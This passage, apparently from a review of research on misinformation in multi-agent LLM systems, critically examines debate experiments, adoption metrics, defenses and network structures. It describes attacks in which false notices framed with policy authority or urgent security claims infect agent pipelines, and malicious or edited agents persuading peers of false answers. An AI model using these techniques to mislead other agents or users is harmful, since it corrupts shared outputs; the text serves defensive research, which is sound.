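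Llama was the exception. Its debates clearly outperformed the vote on ETHICS, but on CWQ they did so only when all three agents were misinformed, and on WinoGrande they stayed below the vote throughout. Llama's debates had run at a lower temperature than its votes, and so with less randomness, which might have explained the difference. When Becker and colleagues repeated the votes at the debates' temperature, the debates still scored 7–9 points lower on WinoGrande.

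Discussion may make agents waver, which could explain how debate raised accuracy even when every agent had read the same false passage. ETHICS and WinoGrande questions have only two possible answers, so an agent that is usually wrong will improve if it starts changing its answer at random. With every model, fully misinformed debates on these two tasks scored between 43% and 52% under voting, which is close to chance. The independent votes they beat had scored between 20% and 40%. Llama's independent vote on WinoGrande had scored 59%, and there discussion lowered accuracy, which wavering would also explain.

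Wavering can't fully explain the gains, though. On CWQ, where a random change almost never produces the right answer, GLM's fully misinformed debates scored 27%, compared with 9% for the vote. With two misinformed agents, most of the debates on the two-option tasks scored well above 50%, so the one agent that wasn't misinformed must have had some influence. Extra computation doesn't explain the gains either. On ETHICS, a majority of 15 misinformed answers was right about 32% of the time with both Llama and GPT-OSS, while their debates reached 43%. The majority of 15 was at most a point or two better than a majority of three.

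Even the successful debates recovered only part of the loss. With all three agents misinformed, they scored 16–45 points lower than a single answer from an agent that had read no misinformation.

### Frequent dissent and the last word

A misinformed agent could damage a debate by being unusually persuasive or by disagreeing with the others unusually often. Becker and colleagues' adoption rate distinguishes these explanations because it counts only cases of disagreement. When the misinformed agent had stated the intended wrong answer in the first turn, uninformed agents that disagreed with it switched to that answer in the second turn 10–32% of the time. When the agent they disagreed with was also uninformed, they switched to its answer 26–71% of the time. The misinformed agent's false answers were less persuasive than those of uninformed dissenters, at least partly because uninformed dissenters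 are usually right.

But misinformed agents dissented far more often, in 50–93% of pairs compared with 7–39% for uninformed ones. Take GPT-OSS on WinoGrande. For each uninformed listener, the chance of a switch between the first two turns was:

switch to the misinformed agent = 0.71 (disagrees) × 0.28 (then adopts) ≈ 0.20

switch to an uninformed peer = 0.07 (disagrees) × 0.71 (then adopts) ≈ 0.05

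The misinformed agent persuaded four times as many listeners as the peer did, although each disagreement was less likely to end in its favor. The paper reports 0.39 and 0.05 switches per debate, a nearly eightfold difference, but these figures appear to count two uninformed listeners for the misinformed agent and only one for the peer, so fourfold is the fairer figure.

Speaking order also mattered. Uninformed agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer 24–62% of the time when it spoke last in each turn, 8–33% when it spoke second, and 0–17% when it spoke first.

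Some of this difference probably comes from how the rate is calculated. If the misinformed agent speaks first, the other two read its answer before giving their own. Any agent it persuades agrees with it from the start and so never counts as disagreeing, while any agent that does disagree has already rejected its answer once. If the misinformed agent speaks last, the others answer before reading its answer, so every later switch to its answer counts as adoption. The rates may therefore exaggerate how much more a misinformed agent harms the group's vote by speaking last.

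Under consensus, speaking last is an advantage because the last speaker decides. When one agent was misinformed, voting beat consensus by 6–13 points on ETHICS with every model and on WinoGrande with GPT-OSS, mainly because of debates in which the misinformed agent spoke last.

Speaking order can also make misinformation look more persuasive than it is. In an earlier set of debates, the misinformed agent always spoke last. With Llama on CWQ, uninformed agents in that set adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 66% of disagreements and an uninformed peer's in only 6%. When the experimenters assigned speaking positions at random, the rates were 32% and 39%. Restricting the earlier set to the same kind of passages didn't remove its large gap, so speaking order is the likely cause.

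In the debates with random positions, the agents' answers moved closer together during discussion. On ETHICS, with one misinformed agent, the share of uninformed agents giving the wrong answer rose from 16% in the first turn to 26–31% in the third, while the share of misinformed agents giving it fell from 53–64% to 31–47%. The average share of wrong answers across all three agents changed little, from about 28–32% to 28–36%. At the start, however, most of the wrong answers came from the misinformed agent, which the other two could outvote. By the end, the errors were spread more evenly, so two agents were more likely to be wrong at once. This may be why debate did worse than the vote on ETHICS.

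*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measures the same tendency as an effective number of independent voters. Three agents count as three voters if their errors are unrelated and as one if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of debate, three agents counted as only 1.02–1.07 voters, compared with 1.70–2.10 for agents that reconsidered their answers alone for as many rounds. Unanimous agreement after a long debate is therefore barely stronger evidence than a single agent's answer.

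The uninformed agents rarely got a misinformed agent to switch to the right answer and keep it. Becker and colleagues also ran five-agent debates on WinoGrande, in which only 10–36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer finished with the right one. Llama's rate rose from 15% with two uninformed peers to 36% with four, but GLM and GPT-OSS showed no such improvement. Uninformed majorities mostly won by outvoting the misinformed agents.

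True information spread more readily than false information. On WinoGrande, giving one of the three agents a passage that supported the right answer produced 48–81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while a single false passage produced only 25–28% of the loss from three. These percentages are rough because the gains were small (3–5 points from one true passage). The difference was smaller on CWQ, and absent there for GLM. It also isn't clear how much the discussion contributed, because the true-passage runs had no matching vote among independent answers.

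### A warning and a verifier

The first of two defenses was a sentence in every agent's instructions warning that any extra information "may be unreliable or incorrect" and telling agents to check it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus, both for GPT-OSS on WinoGrande. The gain under voting was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and task except Llama on CWQ.

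The improvement is more modest as a share of the accuracy lost. With three misinformed agents, the warning recovered between 22% (Llama on ETHICS) and 64% (GPT-OSS on CWQ) of the loss, calculated from the published voting scores. That is useful for a one-sentence warning that requires no extra messages, but most of the loss remained in nearly every case. With one misinformed agent, the warning clearly helped in only three combinations, by 6–10 points, because the other two agents usually outvoted the false answer anyway.

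A warning to distrust extra information could also make agents ignore good information. Becker and colleagues tested this by giving the warning with true passages and with no passage. With voting, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that developers can use the warning without knowing whether the information is reliable.

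The data do not rule out a small loss of accuracy from the warning. When all three agents had a true passage on CWQ, the warning lowered accuracy with every model, by 3–6 points. The true passages had added only 14–16 points, so agents may have lost a fifth or more of the benefit. With about 100 questions, a loss of that size is hard to detect. Under consensus, however, GLM's accuracy on WinoGrande fell by a statistically clear 7 points with no passage and 5 points with three true ones. The warning still looks worthwhile where false information is common, but even a small loss could outweigh the gains when most of the information is true.

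The second defense was a verifier, an extra agent that read the finished discussion, listed every claim the question did not support, and noted whether each seemed plausible. The other agents received this list before they gave their final answers and voted. The verifier changed 2–25% of the groups' answers but never raised accuracy significantly. On ETHICS, it lowered accuracy by 7 points with Llama and 8 with GLM.

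Becker and colleagues attribute the failure to timing, since the agents have already committed themselves by the time the report arrives. This seems plausible and would fit the better results of Huang and colleagues' Inspector, which checks messages while the agents are still working. The verifier's instructions may be equally to blame. Almost any background fact that an agent uses to answer a factual question is unsupported by the question itself, so the report can cast doubt on true claims as easily as false ones. The result counts against this verifier but doesn't show that checking agents in general don't work.

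The experimenters also tested the two defenses unequally. They tried the verifier only with one misinformed agent and only under voting, where the warning had little effect too. In that setting, the warning changed accuracy by between −3 and +10 points, and the verifier changed it by between −8 and +2. The warning still did better, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

The verifier's measured harm depends on which vote it is compared with. To isolate the effect of the verifier's report, the experimenters generated the final answers and votes again without it. With Llama on ETHICS, this repetition alone raised accuracy from 79.8% to 84.2%. Accuracy with the verifier was 77.2%, which is 7 points below the repeated vote but only 2.6 points below the original vote, and the smaller difference is well within chance.

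The experiments included the warning only in debates, so its effect on three independent answers is unknown. If it helped them as much as it helped debates, a vote among them might match a debate with the warning while using about a tenth of the tokens.

### Selected passages and a fixed order

The debates probably overstate the harm of typical misinformation, because they use only passages that both judges considered misleading. On the two-option tasks, those passages lowered a single agent's score by three to seven times as many points as the rejected ones did. Weaker passages would presumably also leave fewer lost points for a debate or a warning to recover. Llama wrote all the passages, so ones written by people, or by someone trying to defeat a particular system, might work differently. False facts written by GLM and GPT-OSS did more harm than Llama's to almost every model that read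 them.

The selection of passages is somewhat unreliable. The two judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.39 to 0.74 on the two criteria. The judges, GLM and GPT-OSS, were also test subjects, so the experimenters may have picked passages that happen to mislead those two models. To check this, they selected passages for each of these models using only the other as judge. Llama was still the least affected model and GLM the most. People reviewed 385 passages, but they only checked whether the passages kept the original false fact and style, and they often disagreed.

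All the debates kept the same speaking order from turn to turn. Random assignment prevents the misinformed agent from always having the best position, but within a debate the same agent still speaks last in every turn. If the order changed between turns, an early speaker would sometimes speak last, and a single misinformed agent might harm consensus less. All three agents also ran on the same model. A mixed group might contain an agent that already knows the disputed fact, which would make discussion more likely to correct the others.

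## How many agents adopt a false claim, and whether they recover

In Becker and colleagues' debates on ETHICS, the share of wrong answers hardly changed while the errors spread from the misinformed agent to the other two. Experimenters have to record which agents hold the false claim in each round to detect this spread. Xie and colleagues designed their experiments around such a record.

### Telling adoption from mention

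Their test looks at what a message implies or depends on, because a search for the claim's wording makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose the false claim in the bridge example is that the bridge opened in 1932, when it really opened in 1936, and that four agents write the following:

| Invented message | Contains "1932" | Adopts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | yes | yes |
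| The note gives 1932, but the archive gives 1936, so the note is wrong. | yes | no |
| The bridge was seven years old in 1939. | no | yes, implies it |
| Rossi can't be the designer, because he only qualified in 1934. | no | yes, depends on it |

A keyword search finds "1932" in two of the four messages, which gives an adoption share of 50%, but the correct share is 75%. The search counts the second agent, which rejected the claim, and misses the third and fourth, which accepted it. With only the first three agents, the search would give the correct share because it would wrongly count one agent and miss another.

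Dependence is harder to judge than implication, because the experimenter has to work out what the agent would have concluded without the claim. Running the agent again with the claim removed would test this more directly but would require many more runs. As Xie and colleagues acknowledge, a yes-or-no label also can't show that an agent partly accepts a claim.

They define false consensus as the adoption share, S(t), rising above a chosen threshold and staying there for a set number of consecutive rounds. The second condition excludes claims that agents accept only briefly. For example, if the threshold were 70% and the minimum were three rounds, a group whose adoption share went from 25% to 75% and back to 50% would not have reached false consensus, because it was above the threshold for only one round.

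Because S(t) is an average over runs, it can hide false consensus in individual groups. If every agent accepts the claim in half of the runs and no agent does in the other half, S(t) is 50% and never crosses the threshold, even though half of the groups unanimously accept the false claim. Applying the definition to each run separately would avoid this.

### One false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested their outdated notice, which said that a data source had moved, in six frameworks (software packages for building multi-agent systems), each with three or four agents.

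In MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Camel, every agent had adopted the claim by the end. In LangChain, the final adoption share averaged 89.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.1 points. If at most one of the four agents had held out in each run, the standard deviation would have been about 12 points, so in some runs at least two agents must have held out.

The claim spread at different speeds depending on how the agents were connected. In chains (LangChain and MetaGPT), it moved forward one agent at a time. In star-shaped groups (LangGraph and CrewAI), it jumped to the other agents once the central agent had adopted it. In fully connected groups (AutoGen and Camel), it reached every agent within three message steps. Agents acting as reviewers or quality checkers didn't reliably stop it.

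In both stars, adoption reached 100% when the notice was in the instructions of the central agent (the hub), but only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it was in those of an ordinary worker (a leaf). Xie and colleagues conclude that LangGraph's hub strictly controls what information gets through.

But the leaf figures are surprisingly low. In a group of four, one worker that keeps stating the claim in its own notice brings the adoption share to 25%. A share of 9.7% means either that the count excludes this worker or that the worker often didn't state the claim. LangGraph's hub chooses which worker acts next, and a worker it never chooses writes nothing. Some of the difference between hub and leaf may therefore come from workers that were never chosen, rather than from the hub rejecting what workers wrote.

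The comparison also mixes the effects of position and authority. The hub sends assignments that the workers are supposed to carry out, but it can question the reports they send back. A fairer test of position alone would give the hub's messages no more authority than the workers'.

### What full adoption means

An agent that passes on an official-looking notice is doing its job, which is to follow instructions. The other agents may have had no evidence against the notice either. For example, a reviewer can check whether a program handles its data correctly but can't tell that the data never moved. In the stories of Yan and colleagues, by contrast, the group had enough true information to find the right answer.

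Xie and colleagues report no runs with a true notice for comparison. A good system would spread a true notice about a data source to every agent, so full adoption of the false notice may show only that these systems pass on instructions efficiently. Giving one agent a document that contradicts the false notice would better test whether the systems can correct an error.

Their attack experiments partly separate the effect of the claim from the effect of its authority. The false claim arrived in an ordinary message, either alone or with a justification. Some versions cited company policy or an administrator's approval, and others presented the claim as an urgent security fix. Each combination of framework, task type and wording had 60 runs, and an attack counted as successful if the claim survived into the final product.

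Without a justification, the claim rarely succeeded in more than 12% of runs, although its success rate was 46.7% in MetaGPT on mathematical problems. With a justification, it succeeded in 77–100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the range was 32–52%. CrewAI's agents had all adopted the notice when it was in the hub's instructions, so the tracer experiment would have been a poor predictor of how CrewAI handles a false message. The 100% adoption figures are best read as results for claims presented with authority.

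### A recovery rate close to zero

To describe how adoption changes over time, Xie and colleagues use an equation for the probability s(t) that an agent holds the claim at round t:

s(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × s(t) + (1 − s(t)) × f(t)

The first term covers agents that already hold the claim, of which a fraction δ drop it each round. The second covers agents that don't hold it yet, each of which picks it up from others with probability f(t), which grows with the number of neighbors that hold the claim and with β, the chance that any one of them passes it on.

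The fitted values of δ were 0 for a star, 0.005 for a one-way chain, 0.020 for a chain with some replies and 0.025 for a fully connected group. Even the highest value means very slow recovery. If no agent adopted the claim anew, the number of rounds needed to halve adoption would be:

ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − 0.025) ≈ 27

The experiment behind these values lasted only five rounds, so it couldn't have shown such a recovery. It also used a random, meaningless codeword instead of a false claim, to get a clean signal. An agent counted as an adopter if its message contained the exact codeword. Agents can't find evidence against a codeword or correct it. In this experiment, δ is the rate at which agents stop repeating the codeword, which may have little to do with how often they would drop a false belief.

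Once all five agents had repeated the codeword, the experimenters recorded all of them as adopters for the remaining rounds. The data therefore could not include a group recovering from full adoption, which helps explain the star's value of exactly 0. The fits are also imprecise. Each one adjusts two parameters to four points on an average curve, and the finest search step that Xie and colleagues describe, 0.01, is too coarse to produce 0.005 or 0.025.

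Fits to the logs of the attack experiments, where agents did spread false claims, gave similar values of δ, from 0 to 0.02. But another set of fits to undefended systems gave 0.08 for LangGraph and 0.10 for AutoGen, compared with 0.000 and 0.002 from the attack logs. At the higher rates, adoption would halve in about eight rounds in LangGraph and seven in AutoGen. These estimates differ too much for δ to be used to predict how long a group needs to recover.

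There is better evidence that false claims spread more easily than corrections. Yan and colleagues traced the agents' evidence to either the deceiver's false testimony or another character's true testimony. Of the agents that held only the true evidence after the first round, 82.87% had also acquired the false evidence by the second. Only 38.31% of those that held just the false evidence had acquired the true evidence. An agent that holds both may not have adopted the false claim, but one that never sees the true evidence has little chance of recovering.

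### Rounds to recovery, and runs that never recover

Xie and colleagues argue that errors become harder to reverse as work builds on them, which they call consensus inertia. An early mistake about a data source, for example, shapes the program, then the tests, then the report, and a late correction has to undo all of them. As evidence, they report that "accumulated polluted rounds" rose from 1.0 when the correction came at step 2 to 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

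These figures measure the erroneous material that built up before the correction, so they would rise with a later correction even if every group recovered immediately. Two systems could both score 3.9 at step 6 even if one dropped the claim in the next round and the other never did. The corrections also went to different agents, an architect at steps 2 and 6 and a quality engineer at step 4. Consensus inertia is plausible, but testing it would require giving the same correction to the same agent at different times and counting the rounds until adoption falls and stays low.

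A measure of how many rounds recovery takes has to account for groups that never recover. Suppose an experimenter follows ten undefended runs for ten rounds after an injection (the numbers are invented). Four recover, after 2, 3, 3 and 4 rounds, and six don't recover within the ten rounds. The average over the recovered runs is 3 rounds, which makes recovery look quick because it leaves out the six runs that didn't recover.

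Now suppose that a defense leaves those four recoveries unchanged and adds four more, after 6, 7, 8 and 9 rounds. The average over the recovered runs rises from 3 to 5.25, so the defense appears to slow recovery down when all it did was rescue groups that would otherwise have stayed wrong. A survival curve avoids this by showing the share of all runs that have not yet recovered:

| Not yet recovered after round | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
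|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 90% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Defended | 100% | 90% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The curves are identical up to round 4, and from round 6 the defended system does better. The area under each curve up to round 10, known as the restricted mean, summarizes the curve in a single number. It equals the average recovery time over all ten runs, counting each unrecovered run as 10 rounds. The restricted mean is 7.2 rounds without the defense and 6.2 with it.

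Some runs may also end early, for instance because of a software failure after three rounds. The Kaplan–Meier method, common in medical trials, uses each run for as long as it lasted:

share not yet recovered after round r = product, over rounds 1 to r, of (1 − recoveries in that round ÷ runs still followed and unrecovered at its start)

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method to measure how long agents put off an action that ends the episode. Agents that never take the action within 20 steps stay in the analysis, with their time recorded only as more than 20 steps. Researchers could treat recovery from misinformation the same way.

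The method assumes that runs that ended early would have had the same chance of recovering as those that continued. That is reasonable if a run ended because of a software failure, but not if it ended because every agent agreed on the false claim. The experimenter should either keep such groups talking for the full number of rounds or count them as unrecovered through the final round.

Recovery can be rare enough that the choice of measure affects the results. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), one malicious agent introduced false information into fully connected discussions of news articles among agents running on GPT-4.1. When the falsehood entered early, only 12.6% of cases ended with conclusions free of it, so an average over the recovered cases would leave out about seven in eight. The falsehood also appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs but in only 37.4% of the normal agents'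 own conclusions, so counting only the agents that adopted it would have understated its effect on the final outputs.

### Recovery counted claim by claim

A long answer can contain many claims, and later agents may correct some false ones but not others. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) split each agent's answer into single claims and followed them through chains of two or three agents that revised each other's work. The 500 chains covered ten subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Its recovery rate is the fraction of hallucinated claims (false or unsupported claims that a model made up) that later agents correct.

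Agents corrected 35.2% of the claims tracked from one agent to the next and left 21.3% as false as before. They made 19.4% less wrong, deleted 11.4% and made 7.3% worse. Most of the rest were true claims that the next agent damaged. The recovery rate is 35% if only corrected claims count, 47% if deleted claims also count, and 66% if claims that became less wrong are included too. Deletion removes falsehoods from the answer, but agents also delete true claims, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three-agent chains.

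These rates describe the models' own mistakes. Jamshidi and colleagues list runs with injected errors in their design but don't report separate results for them. An injected claim might be harder to correct because someone chose it to be convincing.

The chain results also overstate how much revision helped. The average hallucination score, where lower is better, fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third. But each model's average matches that of one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 wrote every first answer, DeepSeek-V3 every second and LLaMA-3-70B every third. The improvement could simply mean that LLaMA hallucinates less. In a smaller comparison with the order changed, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, compared with its 0.418 as the first agent, so revision still seems to help somewhat.

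Part of the hallucination score is based on how similar a claim is to a reference fact in wording and meaning. That part can miss an error such as a wrong year, which leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Jamshidi and colleagues also use a language model as a judge, which should catch some of these errors.

### Claims that outlast the conversation

A group can also appear to recover because the conversation has ended, and then encounter the false claim again in its own records. *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed this with five agents that talked for three rounds. The researchers trained one agent's model to support its answers with detailed evidence, then altered the model's internal parameters so that it gave a false answer to a factual question. The agent was not told to deceive anyone.

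After the conversation, the other agents gave the false answer to 42% of the questions from one dataset with Vicuna, 38% with LLaMA 3 and 51% with Gemma. Without any conversation, the same models gave it at most 1.5% of the time. Ju and colleagues then stored the conversations in a searchable archive and let agents answer with excerpts from it, but without the original conversation. With ten excerpts per question, the rates were almost the same, at 41% for Vicuna, 40% for LLaMA 3 and 51% for Gemma. On a second dataset, Vicuna and Gemma gave clearly fewer false answers from the archive than after the conversation.

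The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now old, so rates for current models may be quite different. But how the claim persisted doesn't depend on the models' age. The honest agents' models never changed, so the claim persisted in the archive rather than in the agents. Deleting or correcting the stored excerpts would probably remove it, but replacing the agents wouldn't.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a loop in which honest agents accept a claim, remember it and publish it again, so the claim can keep circulating after the agents that invented it stop promoting it. An experiment that measures S(t) only until the end of one conversation would miss this effect. Measuring it would require a second conversation that keeps the archive but removes the source of the claim.

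### Stopping claims between agents

Because groups rarely correct themselves, Xie and colleagues try to catch false claims before the next agent reads them. Their "governance layer" is a program that intercepts each message, splits it into individual claims and compares these with a record of confirmed ones. It returns contradicted claims to the sender for rewriting. In Speed mode, it forwards uncertain claims with a warning; in Balanced mode, it checks those from influential agents; and in Strict mode, it checks all of them.

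The experimenters tested these modes on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph with the three kinds of attack message. They also tried three other defenses. In self-reflection, agents review their own messages before sending them. AGrail replaces any message it considers unsafe with a placeholder, and a control-flow guard checks whether each handover from one agent to another is allowed. The averages were:

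| Defense | Final product free of the claim | Usable and free of the claim | Tokens per successful run | Seconds per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

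AGrail and the control-flow guard kept the claim out of most final products, but usually by stopping the system from producing anything usable. The second column of results is essential because the attack success rate alone would have made them look fairly good. Even a usable product can be incorrect, though, and without accuracy figures we can't calculate the recovered loss and compare it with the 96.4% that Huang and colleagues reported.

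The paper's abstract reports that the defense prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the average for the weakest mode, and results in some settings were lower. On LangGraph, Speed prevented only 58.3% of attacks that appealed to policy, and each of the three modes prevented 76.7% of those that posed as security fixes. The averages also include unjustified claims, which mostly failed even without a defense. Excluding them lowers the figures to about 86% for Speed, 90% for Balanced and 93% for Strict. The effect is still large, because justified claims nearly always succeeded in these three frameworks without a defense.

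The layer may have had an information advantage because its checks could use a knowledge base the experimenters had built, while the other defenses had only the normal task text and data source. Speed skips those checks and still did far better than the alternatives, so the knowledge base probably explains only part of the lead. A fairer comparison would give every defense access to the knowledge base.

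The layer seems to work by preventing adoption rather than by speeding up recovery. In LangGraph, final adoption fell from 80% without a defense to 18% with Speed and 4% with Strict, and the fitted β fell from 0.42 to 0.07 and 0.04. The fitted δ also fell, from 0.08 to 0, although Xie and colleagues designed the layer partly to increase it. With so few adopters left, δ is hard to estimate, so the results neither show that the layer hinders recovery nor support the claim that it helps.

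Detecting false claims made almost no difference by itself. When the experimenters removed the layer's ability to block and return messages, 3.1% of final products were free of the claim, compared with 2.2% with no defense. These runs still used about 35,000 tokens each, nearly five times as many as undefended runs.

Speed looks like the best choice of the three modes for most purposes, because Strict uses nearly three times as many tokens to raise the share of usable, uninfected products by five percentage points. But the token figures cover only successful runs, so they have the same flaw as an average over recovered runs. If failed runs use about as many tokens as successful ones, AGrail needs roughly 180,000 tokens for each usable product and Speed about 24,000, although their figures in the table are nearly equal. All the published comparisons involve an injected claim, so they don't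 show how often the layer would block true claims or delay the work when there is no attack.

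## Why studies disagree on the most resilient communication structure

Developers who want to limit the damage from false claims have to decide which agents send messages to which, and the published advice conflicts. Huang and colleagues found hierarchical systems the most resilient. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou and colleagues found that a hierarchical structure succeeded in 3.2% of runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for a sequential structure and 53.0% for a flat one. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that highly connected groups are more vulnerable, but *ResMAS*, by a different team (also Zhou and colleagues), found that more links made a group more resilient. Most of this conflict seems to come from which faults the experimenters introduced, and where, rather than from the structures themselves.

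### Damaged messages in three workflows

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou and colleagues interfere with the messages between agents rather than with the agents themselves. Their 100 tasks come from five domains: online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, repairs to software repositories, and office work. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B, and the study took more than 29,000 runs.

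In the sequential structure, a planner sends a request to a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. The flat structure adds one link to this chain, so the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical structure, a supervisor gives the task to a single worker, checks the worker's evidence and decides.

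The main experiment introduces six types of fault. One drops the planner's request. The other five affect the evidence the worker sends to the next agent: the message is lost, arrives late, is missing some of its content, has corrupted content, or is replaced by an out-of-date message. Only the last two give the receiver false information, so the results apply only partly to misinformation. Even a corrupted message differs from most injected claims, because no agent defends it afterward.

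A run tests resilience only if the injected fault reaches its target, so the experimenters' software compares each message as sent with the message as delivered, or checks the delivery log. These checks confirmed that 15,882 of the scheduled faults (98%) reached their targets. The experimenters separately recorded whether each fault affected later steps and whether the task failed. About 89% of the faults had a traceable effect on later steps and 80% ended in task failure, but 1,457 runs succeeded even though the fault had a traceable effect.

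The researchers compared structures by matching runs on task, model, fault, fault position and repetition, so that only the structure differed. When the evidence message disappeared, switching from the sequential to the flat structure turned 584 failures into successes and no successes into failures. They calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly sampling whole tasks at random, keeping all the runs of each, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Treating 15,882 runs as independent would have made the intervals much too narrow.

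### An extra link that helps at one point

The flat structure's extra link begins after the worker has gathered its evidence, so it can help only with later faults. The matched comparisons fit this well. The flat structure outperformed the sequential one by 66.5 percentage points when the evidence disappeared and by 42.3 when it was corrupted. The advantage was at most 0.5 points when a request was lost and at most 0.7 when an observation (the result that a tool or website returns to the worker) was lost.

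These are the success rates on administration tasks with DeepSeek, counting only tasks that had succeeded without a fault:

| Lost message | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Observation | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Evidence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.4% |

On these tasks the worker looks up one table after another, which often gives it a second chance to find what a lost observation contained. Of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs that lost an observation, the worker received a later table in 82, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. Once the worker has handed over its evidence, it makes no more lookups. The forum, software and office tasks had no second lookup, and no structure succeeded on them after losing a request or an observation.

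The overall figures therefore depend heavily on the choice of faults. Five of the six faults behind the 53.0% hit the evidence message, where the extra link helps. In a second set of runs, only two of the five faults hit that message, and the flat structure's average advantage, calculated from the gains above, was about 22 points instead of 50. An experimenter who dropped only requests would have found almost no difference between the structures.

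### Failures without a warning

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent when the system neither rejects the damaged message nor stops, and the task later fails. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent. The share was 76.2% for messages with missing content, 26.3% for corrupted messages, 10.0% for out-of-date messages, 2.3% for lost requests, and zero for evidence that disappeared or came too late. About a third of all failures lack complete records, so the share among all failures could be somewhat different.

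The extra link mostly removed failures that an operator would have noticed anyway. In matched runs with complete records, the failure rate fell from 94.6% in the sequential structure to 32.1% in the flat one, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6% of runs. Silent failures made up about half of the remaining failures, and nearly all of them came from corrupted or incomplete messages.

On the software tasks, a damaged message did more harm than a missing one. The flat structure still succeeded in 79–100% of runs, depending on the model, when the evidence message disappeared, but every run failed when the message arrived with part of its content missing. The extra link carried the complete evidence in both cases. The deciding agent may have trusted the version that had passed through the verifier. Scoring may also have contributed, since some tasks require intact evidence as well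 as a right answer.

Corrupted evidence is the closest of these faults to misinformation. In the flat structure, it caused failure in 3.1% of runs on the software tasks and 99.6% on the shopping tasks. Because its effect varied so much between tasks, the average advantage of 42.3 points is a poor guide to how much an extra link would help on any particular task.

### One persuasive attacker among six agents

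Yu and colleagues used a very different kind of interference, in which one of six agents defends a wrong answer and explains to the others why they are mistaken. All six agents run on GPT-4o-mini and first answer alone. In each of nine further rounds, they read the answers and reasons of the agents they are linked to and may revise their own. The score is the average accuracy of the five normal agents over three runs.

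The questions were 153 true-or-false statements, 127 commonsense questions and 113 mathematical problems. In one example with two attackers, the statement was that energy cannot be created or destroyed, according to the first law of thermodynamics. One attacker called this misleading because it omits that energy changes form. By the fourth round, a normal agent had changed its answer from true to false.

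The table shows how many percentage points lower final-round accuracy is with one attacker than with none, calculated from the published scores. The third column is the attacker's average share of the messages a normal agent receives, assuming links work in both directions.

| Structure | Links | Attacker's share | Facts | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 10% | 9.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
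| Binary tree | 5 | 17% | 17.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Cycle | 6 | 20% | 13.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Complete | 15 | 20% | 13.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Star | 10 | 33% | 26.1 | 13.1 | 4.6 |

The paper's headline figure, a 29.7% decline for the star structure on facts, is the relative drop from the first round to the tenth. The relative drop is 28% when compared with the runs without an attacker.

The evidence that more connected structures are less resilient is limited. The complete group, in which every agent hears every other, has the most links but lost less accuracy than the star on all three kinds of question. Yu and colleagues also compared the structures' final accuracy with their network efficiency, which is higher when fewer steps separate the agents. The rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.20 for facts, −0.40 for common sense and +0.80 for mathematics. With only five structures, the two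 negative values are weak evidence of a relationship.

The attacker's share of the messages each agent receives explains the results better. In the star, the attacker is the hub, and each outer agent receives messages from the hub and two neighbors, so one message in three is false. In the complete group, each normal agent receives messages from four honest agents and one attacker. When a second attacker raised the false share from 20% to 40%, the drop on facts rose from 13.1 to 35.0 points. The tree doesn't fit this pattern, and the explanation still needs a proper test because it was proposed after the results were known and rests on five structures.

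The attacker's position made less difference here than in the hub and leaf experiments of Xie and colleagues. Moving the attacker from the center of the star to its edge raised final accuracy on commonsense questions only from 53.5% to 55.5%. This is probably because the outer agents in this "star" also seem to form a ring, so an attacker at the edge can still reach three of the other five agents directly. The published efficiency score of 0.833 fits that structure, while a plain star would score 0.667.

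The injected attack can also weaken during an experiment. In the preprint, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the attacker's own answers on the factual statements in the chain, cycle and star. Its accuracy rose by an average of 36.2 points in the second round and settled near 50%, despite its instructions to defend false answers. They interpret this as the group correcting the attacker, but it also means that the attack weakened, possibly by different amounts in different structures. Checking in every round whether the attacker still defended the false answer, and reporting those cases separately, would show how well each structure resists a persistent attacker.

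### Random answers and a majority vote

In *ResMAS*, Zhou and colleagues study agents that fail at random. In each of three rounds, every agent has a probability p of giving a random answer, and a majority vote after the last round decides. If F(p) is the group's accuracy at error rate p, its resilience is:

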